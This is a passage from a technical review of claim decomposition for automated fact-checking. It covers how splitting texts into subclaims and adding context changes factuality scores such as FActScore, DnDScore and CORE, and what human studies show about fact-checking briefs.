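Splitting raised the score on conflicting claims for all four models, but both Llama models did worse on true claims. Two examples from Llama 3.1 8B show why.

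- **Conflicting claim:** Donald Trump "let federal contractors double offshoring jobs" in his first 18 months in office. Without splitting, the model accepted the claim because many contractors had moved jobs abroad. With a separate question about doubling, it noticed that the evidence didn't show this.
- **True claim:** Senator Rand Paul's 2011 budget "included a big cut in the CDC", the US public health agency. One question asked whether the proposed budget significantly reduced the agency's funding. The model went on to ask whether the cut had ever taken effect, found no answer and called the claim conflicting.

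Chungkham calls the second error "overthinking" and found it in 24 of 40 true claims that the model misjudged after splitting. Irrelevant or misleading evidence explained another 12.

In both examples, the model found a gap in the evidence and answered "conflicting". QuanTemp has no label for insufficient evidence, so a stricter reading of the claim can lead to a "conflicting" verdict whether or not that is right. A system that always gave this answer would have an F1 of 38.7 on conflicting claims, almost the same as Llama 3.1 8B's score with splitting. Some of Llama's gain may therefore come from using the label more often. GPT-3.5's result is better evidence that splitting can help, because its scores on true and false claims barely changed.

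Splitting only the claims whose correct label was "conflicting" would have raised Llama 3.1 8B's macro F1 to 52.9. In a real system the correct label isn't available in advance, and using a classifier to predict which claims to split gave a macro F1 of only 47.7.

### Tests with people

Splitting could also help people check claims themselves. Fan, Piktus and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Generating Fact Checking Briefs* with "QABriefs", short lists of questions and answers about a claim. One claim was that the University of Wisconsin-Madison had basically invented Social Security. Its brief covers what Social Security is, when Franklin Roosevelt introduced it and who invented it.

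Crowdworkers judged 500 claims as true, false or in between, and Fan and colleagues compared their verdicts with those of professional fact-checkers. Everyone had a search bar that excluded known fact-checking sites, and some also received a brief. QABriefs raised accuracy by 10% and cut the average time from 8.8 minutes to about 7. In a test with 100 claims and graduate student volunteers, accuracy rose by 4% and time fell by about 20%.

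The question format seems to have contributed to the gain, because a relevant Wikipedia passage helped no more than the search bar alone. Briefs written by people worked better than those from the BART models of the time, but the people had read the professional fact-check before writing their questions, which someone checking a new claim could not do.

The briefs also made people overconfident. About 45% of crowdworkers with a human-written brief never used the search bar, and they were less accurate than those who did. Fan and colleagues do not say that briefs would help professional fact-checkers, who spend between 15 minutes and a day on each claim.

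ClaimDecomp's yes-no questions may be more useful than the open questions in QABriefs. Chen and colleagues asked crowdworkers how much the answers to each set of questions would help them judge 42 claims. ClaimDecomp's questions scored 3.60 out of 5, and QABriefs' questions scored 2.88. But the crowdworkers saw only the questions and did not check any claims.

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 test related kinds of help, but none compares people's accuracy with and without verdicts on subclaims. The closest is *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), in which 22 readers checked a data-driven article claim by claim. Software had picked out 88 of the 161 claims they highlighted, and the readers found the other 73 themselves. They ran an automatic check on 58% of the claims they investigated, but named it the most helpful tool for only 23% of their verdicts. The study explored how people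 work and did not test whether the tools improved their accuracy.

Other results suggest that subclaim verdicts would help only if people could easily check them. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants checked AI-generated answers against a document. Explanations written by a language model and passages retrieved from the document both saved time, but the explanations made people more likely to miss wrong answers. The presentation of evidence also mattered in *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (2026), where participants successfully verified 94% of claims when they could read ranked evidence one sentence at a time, compared with 74% when they received a fixed selection.

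The professional fact-checkers interviewed for *Show Me the Work* (2025) paid close attention to the confidence scores that AI tools display, so the researchers asked how they interpreted the scores. According to a review of earlier work by Pavlíček and colleagues, professionals want explanations that they can replicate and verify, and that name the evidence and make any gaps or uncertainty clear. A list of subclaims could meet these needs if it linked each verdict to its source and marked the questions that the search left unanswered.

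## Scoring the same text with different ways of splitting

When a system uses subclaims to score a long text, there is no single verdict to compare with a fact-checker's. Researchers have instead tested how stable the score is. They rescore the same texts after changing only how a model splits them or adds context to the subclaims, so any difference in the score comes from the method. But without human labels, they can't tell which score is right.

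### Six decomposers on the same biographies

Wanner and colleagues compared six decomposers in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*. They used biographies that Min and colleagues had collected from 12 language models, including GPT-4, ChatGPT and several small open models from 2023, with 500 people covered per model. In five of the decomposers, GPT-3.5 split the text. In the sixth, a grammatical parser split the sentences and GPT-3.5 only made the fragments readable. The verifier, a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, checked the resulting claims against passages from Wikipedia.

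They also proposed *DecompScore* to measure the splitting itself. It is the average number of subclaims per biography that the original sentence supports, according to the same verifier.

| Decomposer | Subclaims per biography | DecompScore | Share supported by the sentence | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russellian examples | 43.5 | 42.3 | 96.0% | 33.0% |
| Prompt to split "as much as possible" | 32.9 | 32.1 | 97.2% | 34.9% |
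| FActScore prompt | 32.6 | 31.7 | 97.2% | 35.3% |
| Parser | 33.2 | 29.2 | 86.0% | 24.1% |
| Prompt with a grammatical analysis | 28.1 | 27.1 | 93.9% | 33.8% |
| WiCE prompt | 20.2 | 20.0 | 98.1% | 33.0% |

The parser had the lowest FActScore, 24.1%. It produced subclaims such as "The bachelor possessed a master's degree", which no encyclopedia would support. The other five methods scored between 33.0% and 35.3%. The WiCE prompt and the Russellian examples both scored 33.0%, although one produced less than half as many subclaims as the other.

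Small shifts can still change which model looks more accurate. The largest Alpaca model scored 3.9 points higher than InstructGPT with the Russellian examples, but 0.4 points lower with the WiCE prompt.

Part of this may have little to do with the quality of the splits, because the original FActScore program lowers the score of any text with fewer than ten subclaims. The WiCE prompt produced only about 11 for a typical Alpaca biography, so many of these texts probably fell below ten and lost points. On GPT-4's longer biographies, the WiCE and FActScore prompts gave almost the same result (54.8% and 55.9%).

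To build the Russellian decomposer, Wanner and colleagues re-split the 21 example sentences from the FActScore prompt by hand into single properties and relations. They then gave GPT-3.5 eight of these examples with each new sentence. The Russellian decomposer was the only one to separate "suspenseful" from "thrilling" in a sentence about Alfred Hitchcock's films.

The examples seem to matter more than the instruction. The FActScore prompt and the one that asks for as much splitting as possible share the same examples, and their DecompScores differ by only 0.4. The two prompts produced identical output on a sentence about the mathematician John Nash. The new examples raised DecompScore by about ten. The number of examples mattered little, since cutting the fixed examples in the FActScore prompt from seven to one added only 1.3 subclaims per biography.

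DecompScore rewards finer splitting because it counts the supported subclaims instead of measuring the share of subclaims that are supported. Ranked by share, the WiCE prompt comes first and the Russellian examples fourth. A worked example in the prompt for *DNDSCORE* splits an astronaut's date of birth into three parts, one of which is "Michael Collins was born on the 31st day of a month." The original sentence supports this subclaim, so it would raise DecompScore by one, as would an exact repetition of another subclaim.

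Wanner and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the ideal number of subclaims for a given text. They also inspected the subclaims of two sentences by hand. They argue that the best decomposer gives the most reliable estimate of a text's accuracy. If so, the 33.0% from the Russellian examples would be more reliable than the 35.3% from FActScore's own prompt, but there are no human labels to confirm this.

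### Larger differences on medical advice

Biographies are easy to split because most of their sentences state facts about one person. Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2025) tried the same design in *MedScore* on 300 answers to medical questions. Doctors had written the answers on a Reddit forum, and Llama 3.1 405B had expanded them with explanations and words of sympathy. GPT-4o-mini split the answers using the FActScore prompt and the MedScore prompt, which has medical examples. VeriScore split them with its own trained model.

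| | FActScore prompt | MedScore | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subclaims per answer | 28.6 | 13.6 | 3.9 |
| Score, GPT-4o judging from memory | 32.0% | 70.5% | 81.9% |
| Score against medical literature | 45.3% | 63.0% | 65.2% |
| Score against the doctor's own answer | 80.9% | 93.4% | 94.4% |

The FActScore prompt turned much of the advice into statements that no source could confirm. From a sentence about what a doctor may recommend "if the tests are rare or uncommon", it produced "The tests are rare." It also turned remarks such as "I spoke to your doctor" into separate subclaims. For three answers, two annotators judged 14 of FActScore's 75 subclaims valid, compared with 28 of MedScore's 39 and 9 of VeriScore's 10.

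VeriScore found nothing to check in 44 of the 300 answers, and Huang and colleagues left those answers out of its average. A decomposer can therefore raise its score by skipping material, so VeriScore's higher score doesn't make it the better method. The validity check covers only three answers and uses criteria written by MedScore's designers, but the fall from 28.6 subclaims per answer to 3.9 doesn't depend on anyone's judgement.

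### Adding context before or after the split

In *DNDSCORE*, Wanner and colleagues used the 12 models' biographies again and varied the order of splitting and adding context. They illustrate the problem with an invented biography of the director Quentin Tarantino that wrongly gives his birth year as 1902 and ends with the sentence "He was one of the most influential directors in 1930s cinema."

| Order of steps | Resulting subclaims | True |
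|---|---|---|
| Split only | He was a director. He worked in 1930s cinema. He was highly influential in directing. | 2 of 3 |
| Split, then add context | All three now mention Tarantino and the 1930s, as in "Quentin Tarantino was an influential 1930s director." | 0 of 3 |
| Add context, then split | Tarantino is an American filmmaker. He was an influential director. He worked in 1930s cinema. He was highly influential in directing. | 3 of 4 |

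Adding context after the split hides the true subclaim that he was a director, because the new version also contains the false date, so one error now counts three times. Adding context before the split has the opposite effect. The rewritten sentence introduces Tarantino as an American filmmaker, and the split makes this introduction a separate subclaim. An earlier sentence already produced the same subclaim, so one easy fact counts as correct twice.

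On the real biographies, both orders raised the score. Wanner and colleagues used the Russellian decomposer and had GPT-4o mini add the context with Gunjal and Durrett's method. They also tried using a single prompt to split the text and add the context. The verifier was again the 7-billion-parameter Llama model.

The DnDScore paper then proposed a different way to judge the results, a method of the same name. The verifier receives the reference text, the subclaim and its context, and judges whether the subclaim alone is true. The context is meant to identify the subject without becoming part of what the verifier checks.

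| Method | Statement judged alone | Subclaim judged with context alongside |
|---|---|---|
| Split only | 33.0% | 41.5% (context: the original sentence) |
| Split, then add context | 46.0% | 46.4% |
| Add context, then split | 44.6% | 61.5% |
| Both in one step | 47.7% | 51.6% |

The same biographies can therefore score anywhere from 33.0% to 61.5%, a far wider range than among the five prompted decomposers. The models' ranking also changes, although Wanner and colleagues describe it as consistent. ChatGPT is second with splitting only but fourth, behind Alpaca 65B and InstructGPT, under the method that gives 61.5%.

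To find out why the scores rose, they compared verdicts on the short and rewritten versions from the one-step prompt. Rewriting changed about 16% of the verdicts from false to true and about 3% from true to false. In nearly half of the changes to true, the rewrite had replaced a pronoun. For instance, the verifier rejected "She has appeared in several television series" but accepted the same sentence when "Susan Sarandon" replaced "She."

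This result reflects the verifier as much as the subclaim. The verifier's prompt already names the biography's subject, so a capable model would have known who "she" was. A current model would probably make this mistake less often, so adding the name would raise the score less.

In other cases, added context kept the verifier from accepting a false claim. The verifier accepted "She wrote for the school's newspaper" about the journalist Nikole Hannah-Jones, who did write for her high school's paper. It rejected the version that named Wesleyan University, the school the biography referred to.

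Added context can also introduce errors. In an example that Wanner and colleagues present as a case where context helped, the rewritten subclaim calls Prince Daniel of Sweden a sibling of Prince Carl Philip, who is actually his brother-in-law. The verifier accepted this subclaim but rejected the shorter version, which correctly says that Daniel belongs to the royal family.

The 61.5% is especially suspect. The same subclaims scored 44.6% when judged alone, and only the verifier's prompt differs. That prompt contains the rewritten sentence the subclaims came from, so it presents the claim itself as context. A weak verifier could answer "true" because the context supports the subclaim, without finding support in the reference text. Results from the one-step prompt fit this explanation. When the prompt included the context alongside the short subclaim, 16.5% of verdicts changed to "true" and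 only 0.5% to "false".

Nobody checked by hand which of the changed verdicts were right. For InstructGPT, a rough comparison is possible with the original FActScore study, in which human checkers gave its biographies of a separate set of people a score of 42.5%. The automatic score was 40.1% with splitting only, 57.0% with context added afterwards and 70.2% with the method that averages 61.5%. The people and the subclaims differ, but the comparison gives some reason to doubt that the higher scores are more accurate. The next section covers tests with human labels, which examine the effect of added context more directly.

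### A comparison with human scores

*TriQua* adds human labels to the comparison of splitting methods and uses much newer verifiers. It scores 157 ChatGPT biographies from Min and colleagues' data, for which people had labelled every subclaim. RefChecker splits text into triples of subject, relation and object. TriQua's own method also uses triples, but attaches each time, place or other detail as a separate unit that can be right or wrong on its own. VeriScore keeps such details inside the subclaim.

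With Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model from 2026, automatic scores for biographies differed from human scores by an average of 8.2 percentage points for TriQua, 8.5 for RefChecker and 9.0 for VeriScore. The best and worst methods were less than one point apart with four of the five models tested, and 2.2 points apart with the fifth, GPT-OSS-120B. Changing the splitting method therefore removed only a small part of the error on biographies.

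The comparison slightly favours fine splitting, because the human score is a share of atomic facts. A method that counts similar units should come closer to it for that reason alone. Each method also gives the verifier different instructions, so the methods differ in more than how they split the text.

### Repeated and trivial subclaims

Repetition changes a score only when the repeated material is more or less accurate than the rest. Suppose five of a text's ten subclaims are true. Adding five more copies of a true subclaim raises the score from 50% to 67%, while adding five more copies of a false one lowers it to 33%.

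Decomposers often produce redundant subclaims. The FActScore prompt, for example, tends to produce subclaims that each restate the last one and add a detail. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, annotators who didn't know which method had produced the subclaims rated FActScore's splits as highly complete but gave them almost no credit for uniqueness.

A model can exploit this by writing trivial or repetitive text. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, point out that a biography of Joe Biden could get a perfect score by stating ten times that he is human. They trained two models, Mistral-7B and the older GPT-2 (2019), to write biographies full of obvious facts. GPT-2's biographies of this kind scored 82.2% on FActScore, while Mistral's ordinary ones scored 54.0%.

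Their remedy, CORE, selects which subclaims to verify. It first gives each subclaim *c* a weight for how surprising it is:

w(c) = the smallest value of −log p(c | h) over a list of trivial statements h

Here h might be "this person exists" or "this person is famous", and p is a model's estimate of how likely the subclaim is if h is true. Using natural logarithms, a subclaim that is 95% likely gets a weight of about 0.05, and one that is 1% likely gets 4.6. CORE then picks the set of subclaims with the largest total weight, under two conditions:

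- No subclaim in the set may entail another.
- At least a chosen share of the set must follow from the sentences it came from.

Suppose a split yields "Michael Collins was a pilot", "Michael Collins was the Command Module Pilot" and a longer version that adds the Apollo 11 mission and the year. Each longer statement entails the shorter ones, so CORE can keep only one of the three, and the weights favour the longest. CORE therefore partly undoes the split in such cases. The final score is still an unweighted percentage, but it covers only the selected subclaims.

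| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with CORE |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, trained to be trivial | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, trained to repeat itself | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trained to be trivial | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, trained to repeat itself | 35.4% | 5.4% |

CORE clearly stops these tricks, but we don't know whether it makes the scores of ordinary text more accurate, because Jiang and colleagues did not compare those scores with human labels. On ordinary medical answers, CORE lowered the score from 83.4% to 71.3%, and either figure could be closer to the truth.

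*DNDSCORE* gives a rough idea of how much repetition affects scores when nobody is trying to inflate them. In biographies that had only been split, CORE removed almost half of the subclaims, but the score fell only from 33.0% to 32.3%. True subclaims must have been repeated about as often as false ones. When context was added before splitting, CORE lowered the score from 44.6% to 40.9%. Repetition therefore explains about 3 of the 11.6 points gained by adding context first. It could explain more, because CORE missed some rewordings and kept several versions of "Dr. Dre was a rapper".

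CORE also doesn't repair bad splits. When Huang and colleagues applied it to the 39 MedScore subclaims that their annotators had checked, it removed 9 of the 28 valid ones and 4 of the 11 invalid ones. It removed the two redundant subclaims, as intended, but the valid share rose only from 72% to 73%.

*TriQua* uses a simpler step that counts identical units once. In its example, Ronaldo won two trophies while playing for Corinthians. The split attaches the club to each trophy, which makes four units from three pieces of information. Merging the duplicates brought the scores closer to the human scores.

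### Weighting subclaims by importance

How surprising a subclaim is doesn't reliably show how important it is. In a biography of a chemist, her dog's name is harder to guess than her profession, but getting her profession wrong is a worse error than getting the dog's name wrong. More recent work tries to weight subclaims by how much they matter to the reader.

Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, measured how little a serious error can affect an ordinary score. They had GPT-4o answer 6,733 questions in a paragraph each, then write two edited versions of each answer, one with the most important piece of information removed and one with it falsified. One edit changed Geronimo's tribe from Apache to Sioux. GPT-4o also split the answers into subclaims, checked them and labelled each one vital, okay or less important. The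 results below are for questions with a single correct answer.

| Measure | Original | Key fact removed | Key fact falsified |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 82.6% | 82.8% | 76.6% |
| Share of vital subclaims supported | 72.8% | 72.2% | 48.7% |
| Answers with an unsupported vital subclaim | 45.0% | 42.2% | 89.5% |

Falsifying the answer to the question lowered FActScore by only 6 points, but by 24 points when only vital subclaims counted. Removing the answer changed neither score much, because both check only the statements in the text. Detecting omissions requires a list of facts the text should contain. With such a list, the share of vital facts found in the text fell from 52.4% to 27.5% when the key fact was missing.

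The last row of the table also shows a difficulty for strict verdicts, since 45% of the unedited answers had at least one unsupported vital subclaim. Some of these subclaims must be real errors, but the study doesn't separate them from the verifier's mistakes. The test is also somewhat circular, because the same model selected which fact to falsify and later labeled which subclaims were vital.

For open-ended requests such as biographies, weighting helped much less. Falsifying a key fact lowered FActScore by 4.8 points and the vital-only score by 7.3. These answers had about 11 vital subclaims each, compared with about 4 for questions with a single answer, so one error still had little effect. Wanner and colleagues leave the exact weights open and suggest that they depend on users' preferences and the type of question.

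Other papers derive the weights differently. In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) have a model rate each fact in a reference list from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for salience (how central the fact is to the topic). The rescaled sum of the two ratings determines how much a text loses by omitting the fact. *MAD-Fact* (2025) has several strong models answer the same question and gives more weight to facts that more of them mention. This requires no ratings, but it would undervalue an important fact that most of the models leave out.

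*VetScore* weights subclaims by the harm a vet could cause by acting on them if they were wrong. A model rates that harm from 1 to 5, and the rating is raised to the power of 2.426, so an unsupported drug dose rated 5 counts about 50 times as much as a remark rated 1. Veterinary experts rated the same subclaims for support and harm, so the model-based score could be compared with a weighted human score.

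The benefit of weighting by harm depended on how the system combined the results. For the total amount of unsupported risk in a passage, weighting raised the correlation with the experts from 0.67 to 0.74 when Gemini 3.6 Flash was the judge. For the share of a passage's risk that the sources supported, it lowered the correlation slightly, from 0.77 to 0.76, so ignoring harm predicted the experts' harm-weighted share just as well. Weights can change this share only in passages that mix supported and unsupported subclaims, because the share is always 100% when every subclaim is supported and 0% when none is.

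## Experiments on missing and added context

The biographies in the DnDScore study scored much higher when context was added to their subclaims, but nobody had checked which scores were right. Finding out requires defining a good rewrite and running tests with human labels or controlled evidence.

Choi, Palomaki and colleagues (2021), in *Decontextualization*, supplied a definition that later work on fact-checking builds on. Suppose a sentence *s* appears in a context *c*. A rewritten sentence *s′* is a valid decontextualisation if it meets two conditions:

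1. A reader can interpret *s′* without any context.
2. On its own, *s′* has the same truth-conditional meaning that *s* has in *c*.

The *truth-conditional meaning* of a sentence is what must be the case for it to be true, excluding anything the speaker merely implies. Suppose someone asks whether Croatia has ever won the football World Cup and is told that "their best result thus far" was reaching the 2018 final. The rewriting must name the team and the tournament, but it can lose the implied "no". A political claim that misleads by implication could lose its misleading part in the same way, even if the rewriting meets both conditions.

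Choi and colleagues allow "thus far" to stay because they assume that the rewritten sentence keeps its original time and place. This assumption doesn't always hold in fact-checking, because a fact-checker may compare an old claim with newer evidence.

Their annotators used six kinds of edit:

| Edit | Example |
|---|---|
| Replace a pronoun or vague phrase | "The copper statue" becomes "The Statue of Liberty" |
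| Complete a name | "Meg" becomes "Megan 'Meg' Griffin" |
| Remove a linking expression | "For instance" disappears from a sentence about Alaska |
| Narrow a phrase | "All fights" gains "in the Ultimate Fighting Championship" |
| Narrow the whole sentence | A film's Palme d'Or win gains "at the 2018 Cannes Film Festival" |
| Add background | "Charles Darwin" gains "an English naturalist and biologist" |

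Adding background is optional and only makes the sentence easier to read. In a sample of 200 sentences, 10% gained some. This is the riskiest edit for a fact-checker, who must then find evidence for a detail that the claim didn't need. Choi and colleagues also suggest removing linking expressions such as "therefore", but in a disputed claim that word may be the only sign that one event caused another.

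Annotators judged that about 30% of the Wikipedia sentences needed no changes, about 60% could be repaired with small edits, and about 10% could not. They often disagreed about which sentences could not be repaired (agreement was only 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). In a pilot study, news and literary text were substantially harder than Wikipedia. Within Wikipedia, annotators had more trouble with medical and mathematical articles. Most of the later experiments use biographies, which are near the easy end of this range.

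Choi and colleagues also trained an 11-billion-parameter T5 model to do the rewriting. Two of the researchers judged 100 examples and found 67.5% of the model's rewritings sufficient and correct, compared with 78.5% of those by people. The model mostly erred by leaving out context and very rarely invented any.

A subclaim rewritten with too little context can match evidence about the wrong person, place or time. If the rewrite adds too much context, a verifier may reject a true subclaim because an added detail is missing from the evidence. If the added context is wrong, the verifier checks a statement that isn't in the original text.

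### One name, several people

A biography can be false even when each fact in it is true of someone with the subject's name. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) gives an example that Llama-2-13b-chat wrote about "Dick Hanley". The biography gives his birth year as 1936 and his year of death as 1970. The swimmer Dick Hanley was born in 1936, but the man who died in 1970 was an American football figure with the same name. Wikipedia supports each fact about one of the two men, so the biography's FActScore is 100%.

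Replacing "he" with "Dick Hanley" doesn't solve this, because both men have that name. A subclaim that "the swimmer Dick Hanley" died in 1970 would correctly fail the fact-check.

To see how often models merge people, Chiang and Lee collected 500 names from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages. Each name belonged to 4.6 people on average. They gave models the five most relevant Wikipedia passages for each name and asked for a biography based only on those. They then proposed D-FActScore, which changes how the subclaims are checked:

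1. Group the subclaims by the person a reader would take them to be about.
2. Find the Wikipedia page that best fits each group.
3. Check every subclaim in the group against that page alone.

The score is the share of all subclaims that pass. The table shows results from human annotators, who checked 100 biographies per model. The last two columns give averages per biography.

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People a reader would identify | People the facts came from |
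|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.0 | 1.7 |

Llama scores higher than Tulu on FActScore but lower on D-FActScore. Chiang and Lee found that Llama was good at copying sentences from the passages, which kept individual facts correct, but worse at telling the people apart. ChatGPT usually wrote a separate biography for each person.

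An automatic version of D-FActScore, run on GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT, ranked the three models in the same order as the human annotators did but missed much of the problem. It lowered Llama's score by 9 points, while the annotators lowered it by 16.

These drops were measured with 2023 models on names chosen for their ambiguity, so they are weak evidence about ordinary text or current models. The scoring flaw doesn't depend on the model, though. Any method that checks subclaims one at a time, against pages about anyone with the right name, can give a perfect score to a biography that merges different people.

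Missing context can also make a system reject a true claim. *TriQua* gives the example of France having 64.5 million people as of 2026, excluding its overseas departments. A method that splits text into triples produces "France has population of 64.5 million" and puts the year and the exclusion in separate triples. A source that counts the overseas departments will give a higher figure, so a strict verifier could reject the first triple.

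### How much context is enough

Gunjal and Durrett try to define how much context a subclaim should include. In their example, a subclaim about the footballer Ann Jansson wrongly credits her with a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. The medallist was a race walker also called Ann Jansson, so a fact-checker given only the name can mark the false subclaim as true. Both women are Swedish, so the subclaim needs the word "footballer" to tell them apart.

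To state their two criteria, let *c* be a subclaim from a response *r* to a prompt *x*, and let I(c | x, r) be the meaning of *c* in that context.

- **Decontextuality:** the rewritten subclaim *m*, read alone, must have the meaning I(c | x, r).
- **Minimality:** if M is the set of rewritings that meet the first criterion, choose the *m* in M with the largest |E(m)|, where E(m) is the set of documents that fully support *m*.

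The definition of decontextuality is the same as Choi and colleagues'. Minimality is new, but it is hard to apply literally because nobody can count every document that supports a sentence. It also can't be used to choose between wordings of a false subclaim, the kind a fact-checker most needs to catch. No accurate document supports a false subclaim under any wording, so all the candidate rewritings have a count of zero.

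Gunjal and Durrett's two-prompt method, which they ran on GPT-4 Turbo, therefore only approximates the criteria. They call its output a *molecular fact* because it can be larger than an atomic one. The first prompt checks whether the model can recall other people with the same name. If several people are called Charles Osgood but the model can recall only one, it will miss the ambiguity. Current models can recall more people, but most people who share a name are too obscure for any model to recall. The method also assumes that each subclaim has only one ambiguous name. Metropolitansky and Larson object that it makes the model resolve every ambiguity, even those the text doesn't settle, and that relying on the model's memory instead of the text can introduce errors.

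### Details that the evidence doesn't confirm

Gunjal and Durrett tested the harm from unnecessary context with purpose-built evidence. They started with 812 claims from ChatGPT's answers in the Factcheck-Bench dataset and split the answers with FActScore's prompt. They then rewrote each subclaim with a simple prompt and, separately, with SAFE's more restrictive prompt.

The subclaim "The album was released in 2018" was rewritten to identify the album as the "Blackpink in Your Area" compilation album. The rewritten version also entails another subclaim from the same answer, that "Blackpink in Your Area" is a compilation album. A model then wrote an article that was meant to support everything in the answer except that fact. If a verifier used this article to check both versions and accepted the original but rejected the rewritten one, the added word "compilation" had caused the rejection.

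Some of the additions were necessary. For example, "All taxes must be paid by April 15" is true only in some countries, so adding "In the US" specifies the country. The researchers therefore read the flagged rewritings and removed those with necessary additions.

| Share of the dataset | SAFE's prompt | Simple prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting entailed another subclaim and suitable evidence could be written | 8.5% | 23.4% |
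| Verifier accepted the original but not the rewriting | 3.9% | 13.4% |
| Researchers judged the addition unnecessary | 1.7% | 9.6% |

At these rates, a biography with 35 subclaims would have, on average, between 0.6 and 3.4 subclaims with a risky addition. This is enough to affect a verdict that requires every subclaim to pass.

The figures count rewritings that are vulnerable to error, not actual errors. The test article deliberately left out that the album is a compilation, but real evidence might well mention it. However, the test can only detect an addition that repeats another subclaim from the same answer, so it would miss a detail that the model added from memory. Gunjal and Durrett did not run their own two-prompt method through this test, so its figure is unknown.

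### Ambiguous names with and without context

Gunjal and Durrett next tested whether added context helps when names are actually ambiguous, using 726 of the subclaims that Chiang and Lee's annotators had labelled. AlignScore, the small entailment model from 2023, compared each version of a subclaim with the Wikipedia pages of the people who shared the name. They counted a judgement as correct only if it matched the human label and any support came from the right person's page.

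| Version | All subclaims | Supported | Unsupported | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare subclaim | 68.7% | 77.5% | 22.4% | 7.6 |
| SAFE's prompt | 73.4% | 81.3% | 31.9% | 9.9 |
| Molecular facts | 74.7% | 81.5% | 38.8% | 15.0 |
| Simple prompt | 76.2% | 84.3% | 33.6% | 15.6 |

Every method of adding context improved accuracy on both supported and unsupported subclaims, but even the best method correctly rejected fewer than four in ten unsupported ones. Overall accuracy obscures this because about 84% of the subclaims were supported. Averaging the accuracies for the two groups gives 50% for the bare subclaims and 60% for molecular facts.

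Molecular facts did best on unsupported subclaims, leading to 45 correct rejections, compared with 39 for the simple prompt and 26 for the bare versions. The lead over the simple prompt is only six subclaims, and the percentages imply that there were only 116 unsupported subclaims in total.

Adding context reduced one type of error and increased another. True subclaims that matched the pages of several people fell from 16.2% of all cases with the bare wording to 9.2% with molecular facts, because the added details ruled out wrong people. But true subclaims that matched no page rose from 1.8% to 4.8%, because the details sometimes ruled out the right page too.

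A stronger verifier would probably make fewer mistakes with every version. It might infer from a page that the person is the footballer even if the page never uses that word. But if a bare subclaim is true of a namesake, the verifier could not detect that this is the wrong person, because nothing in the wording identifies the intended one.

The accuracy figures don't show whether the added details were necessary, so the researchers also classified a sample of 25 subclaims by hand.

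| Method | Clear and minimal | Unnecessary detail | Still ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 4 | 14 | 7 |
| SAFE's prompt | 6 | 0 | 19 |
| Molecular facts | 13 | 6 | 6 |

The sample is too small for fine comparisons, but the difference between the two existing prompts is large. SAFE's prompt added little context and left most subclaims ambiguous, while the simple prompt resolved most of the ambiguity but usually added more context than needed. The molecular method came closest to resolving ambiguity without adding unnecessary context, but failed to do so in about half of the cases.

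### Whether missing context changes the verdict

Metropolitansky and Larson argue that people can't reliably judge whether a subclaim has enough context just by reading it. Their example is "John Smith supports government regulations", which seems clear but comes from a sentence about his views in a podcast episode on electric vehicles. A search might find that he opposes regulation of AI or healthcare, and the system would then reject a subclaim that was accurate in context.

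The opposite can happen too. A subclaim about how "the court" helped secure Bush's presidency by halting the Florida recount doesn't name the court, but it can only be the US Supreme Court. Metropolitansky and Larson therefore count context as missing only if adding it would change the outcome of the check. Their test has three steps:

1. A model writes a full version of the subclaim, with as much context as possible. The full version must entail the short one. If there is nothing to add, the test stops.
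2. The system searches separately for evidence on the short version and on the full version.
3. A model judges whether each version has support from its own evidence. If the short version does, the model also checks whether that same evidence supports the full version.

They applied it to 49,791 subclaims that four methods, all using GPT-4o, had extracted from Bing Chat's answers. The methods were VeriScore, SAFE, the one-step prompt from DnDScore and their own system, Claimify. They ran every search on both Google and Bing. The last column gives the range over all methods and both search engines.

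| Outcome | Short version | Full version | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing to add | Same as the short version | 10–16% |
| 2 | Supported | Supported by both sets of evidence | 48–52% |
| 3 | Supported | Supported only by its own evidence | 7–10% |
| 4 | Supported | Supported only by the short version's evidence | 5–7% |
| 5 | Supported | Not supported | 7–8% |
| 6 | Not supported | Supported | 4–6% |
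| 7 | Not supported | Not supported | 8–11% |

The verdict changed in outcomes 5 and 6, which together account for 11.5% to 13.5% of subclaims, depending on the method and the search engine. The methods differ by less than two percentage points with either engine, and none came close to eliminating these changes.

In outcome 3, both versions pass, but for different reasons. For example, the subclaim "Miller has been described as an architect" comes from a sentence calling Miller the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies. A search on the short version might find a John Miller who designs buildings, while a search on the full version finds the political adviser Stephen Miller. A reader who followed the short version's link would then find evidence about the wrong man. This failure matters for systems that show their sources, and checking only the verdicts would not reveal it.

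Metropolitansky and Larson treat outcome 4 as a point in favour of the short version, because its search found evidence for both versions while the longer search failed. It is also a direct sign of noise, since in 5% to 7% of cases the search with the full version missed existing evidence for that version. In outcome 5, both searches may have missed existing evidence for some subclaims. The test didn't check each subclaim twice with identical wording, which would have shown how often verdicts change by chance. Google and Bing gave similar percentages, so the overall rate doesn't depend on one search engine, but individual verdicts could still have been unstable.

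Two other choices in the test make it harder for the full version to pass. The system used short search-engine snippets instead of whole pages, and a snippet has little room to confirm several details. The judging model was also instructed to reject a statement if any part of it lacked support. Both choices would move subclaims into outcome 5, which is indeed more common than outcome 6.

The full version is also a questionable standard because it contains as much context as possible, contrary to the minimality criterion. If the surrounding answer contains a mistake, the full version can repeat it. In the invented Tarantino biography, the true subclaim that he was a director would become the false subclaim that he was a director of the 1930s. The test would count this as a changed verdict, even though the short version was right.

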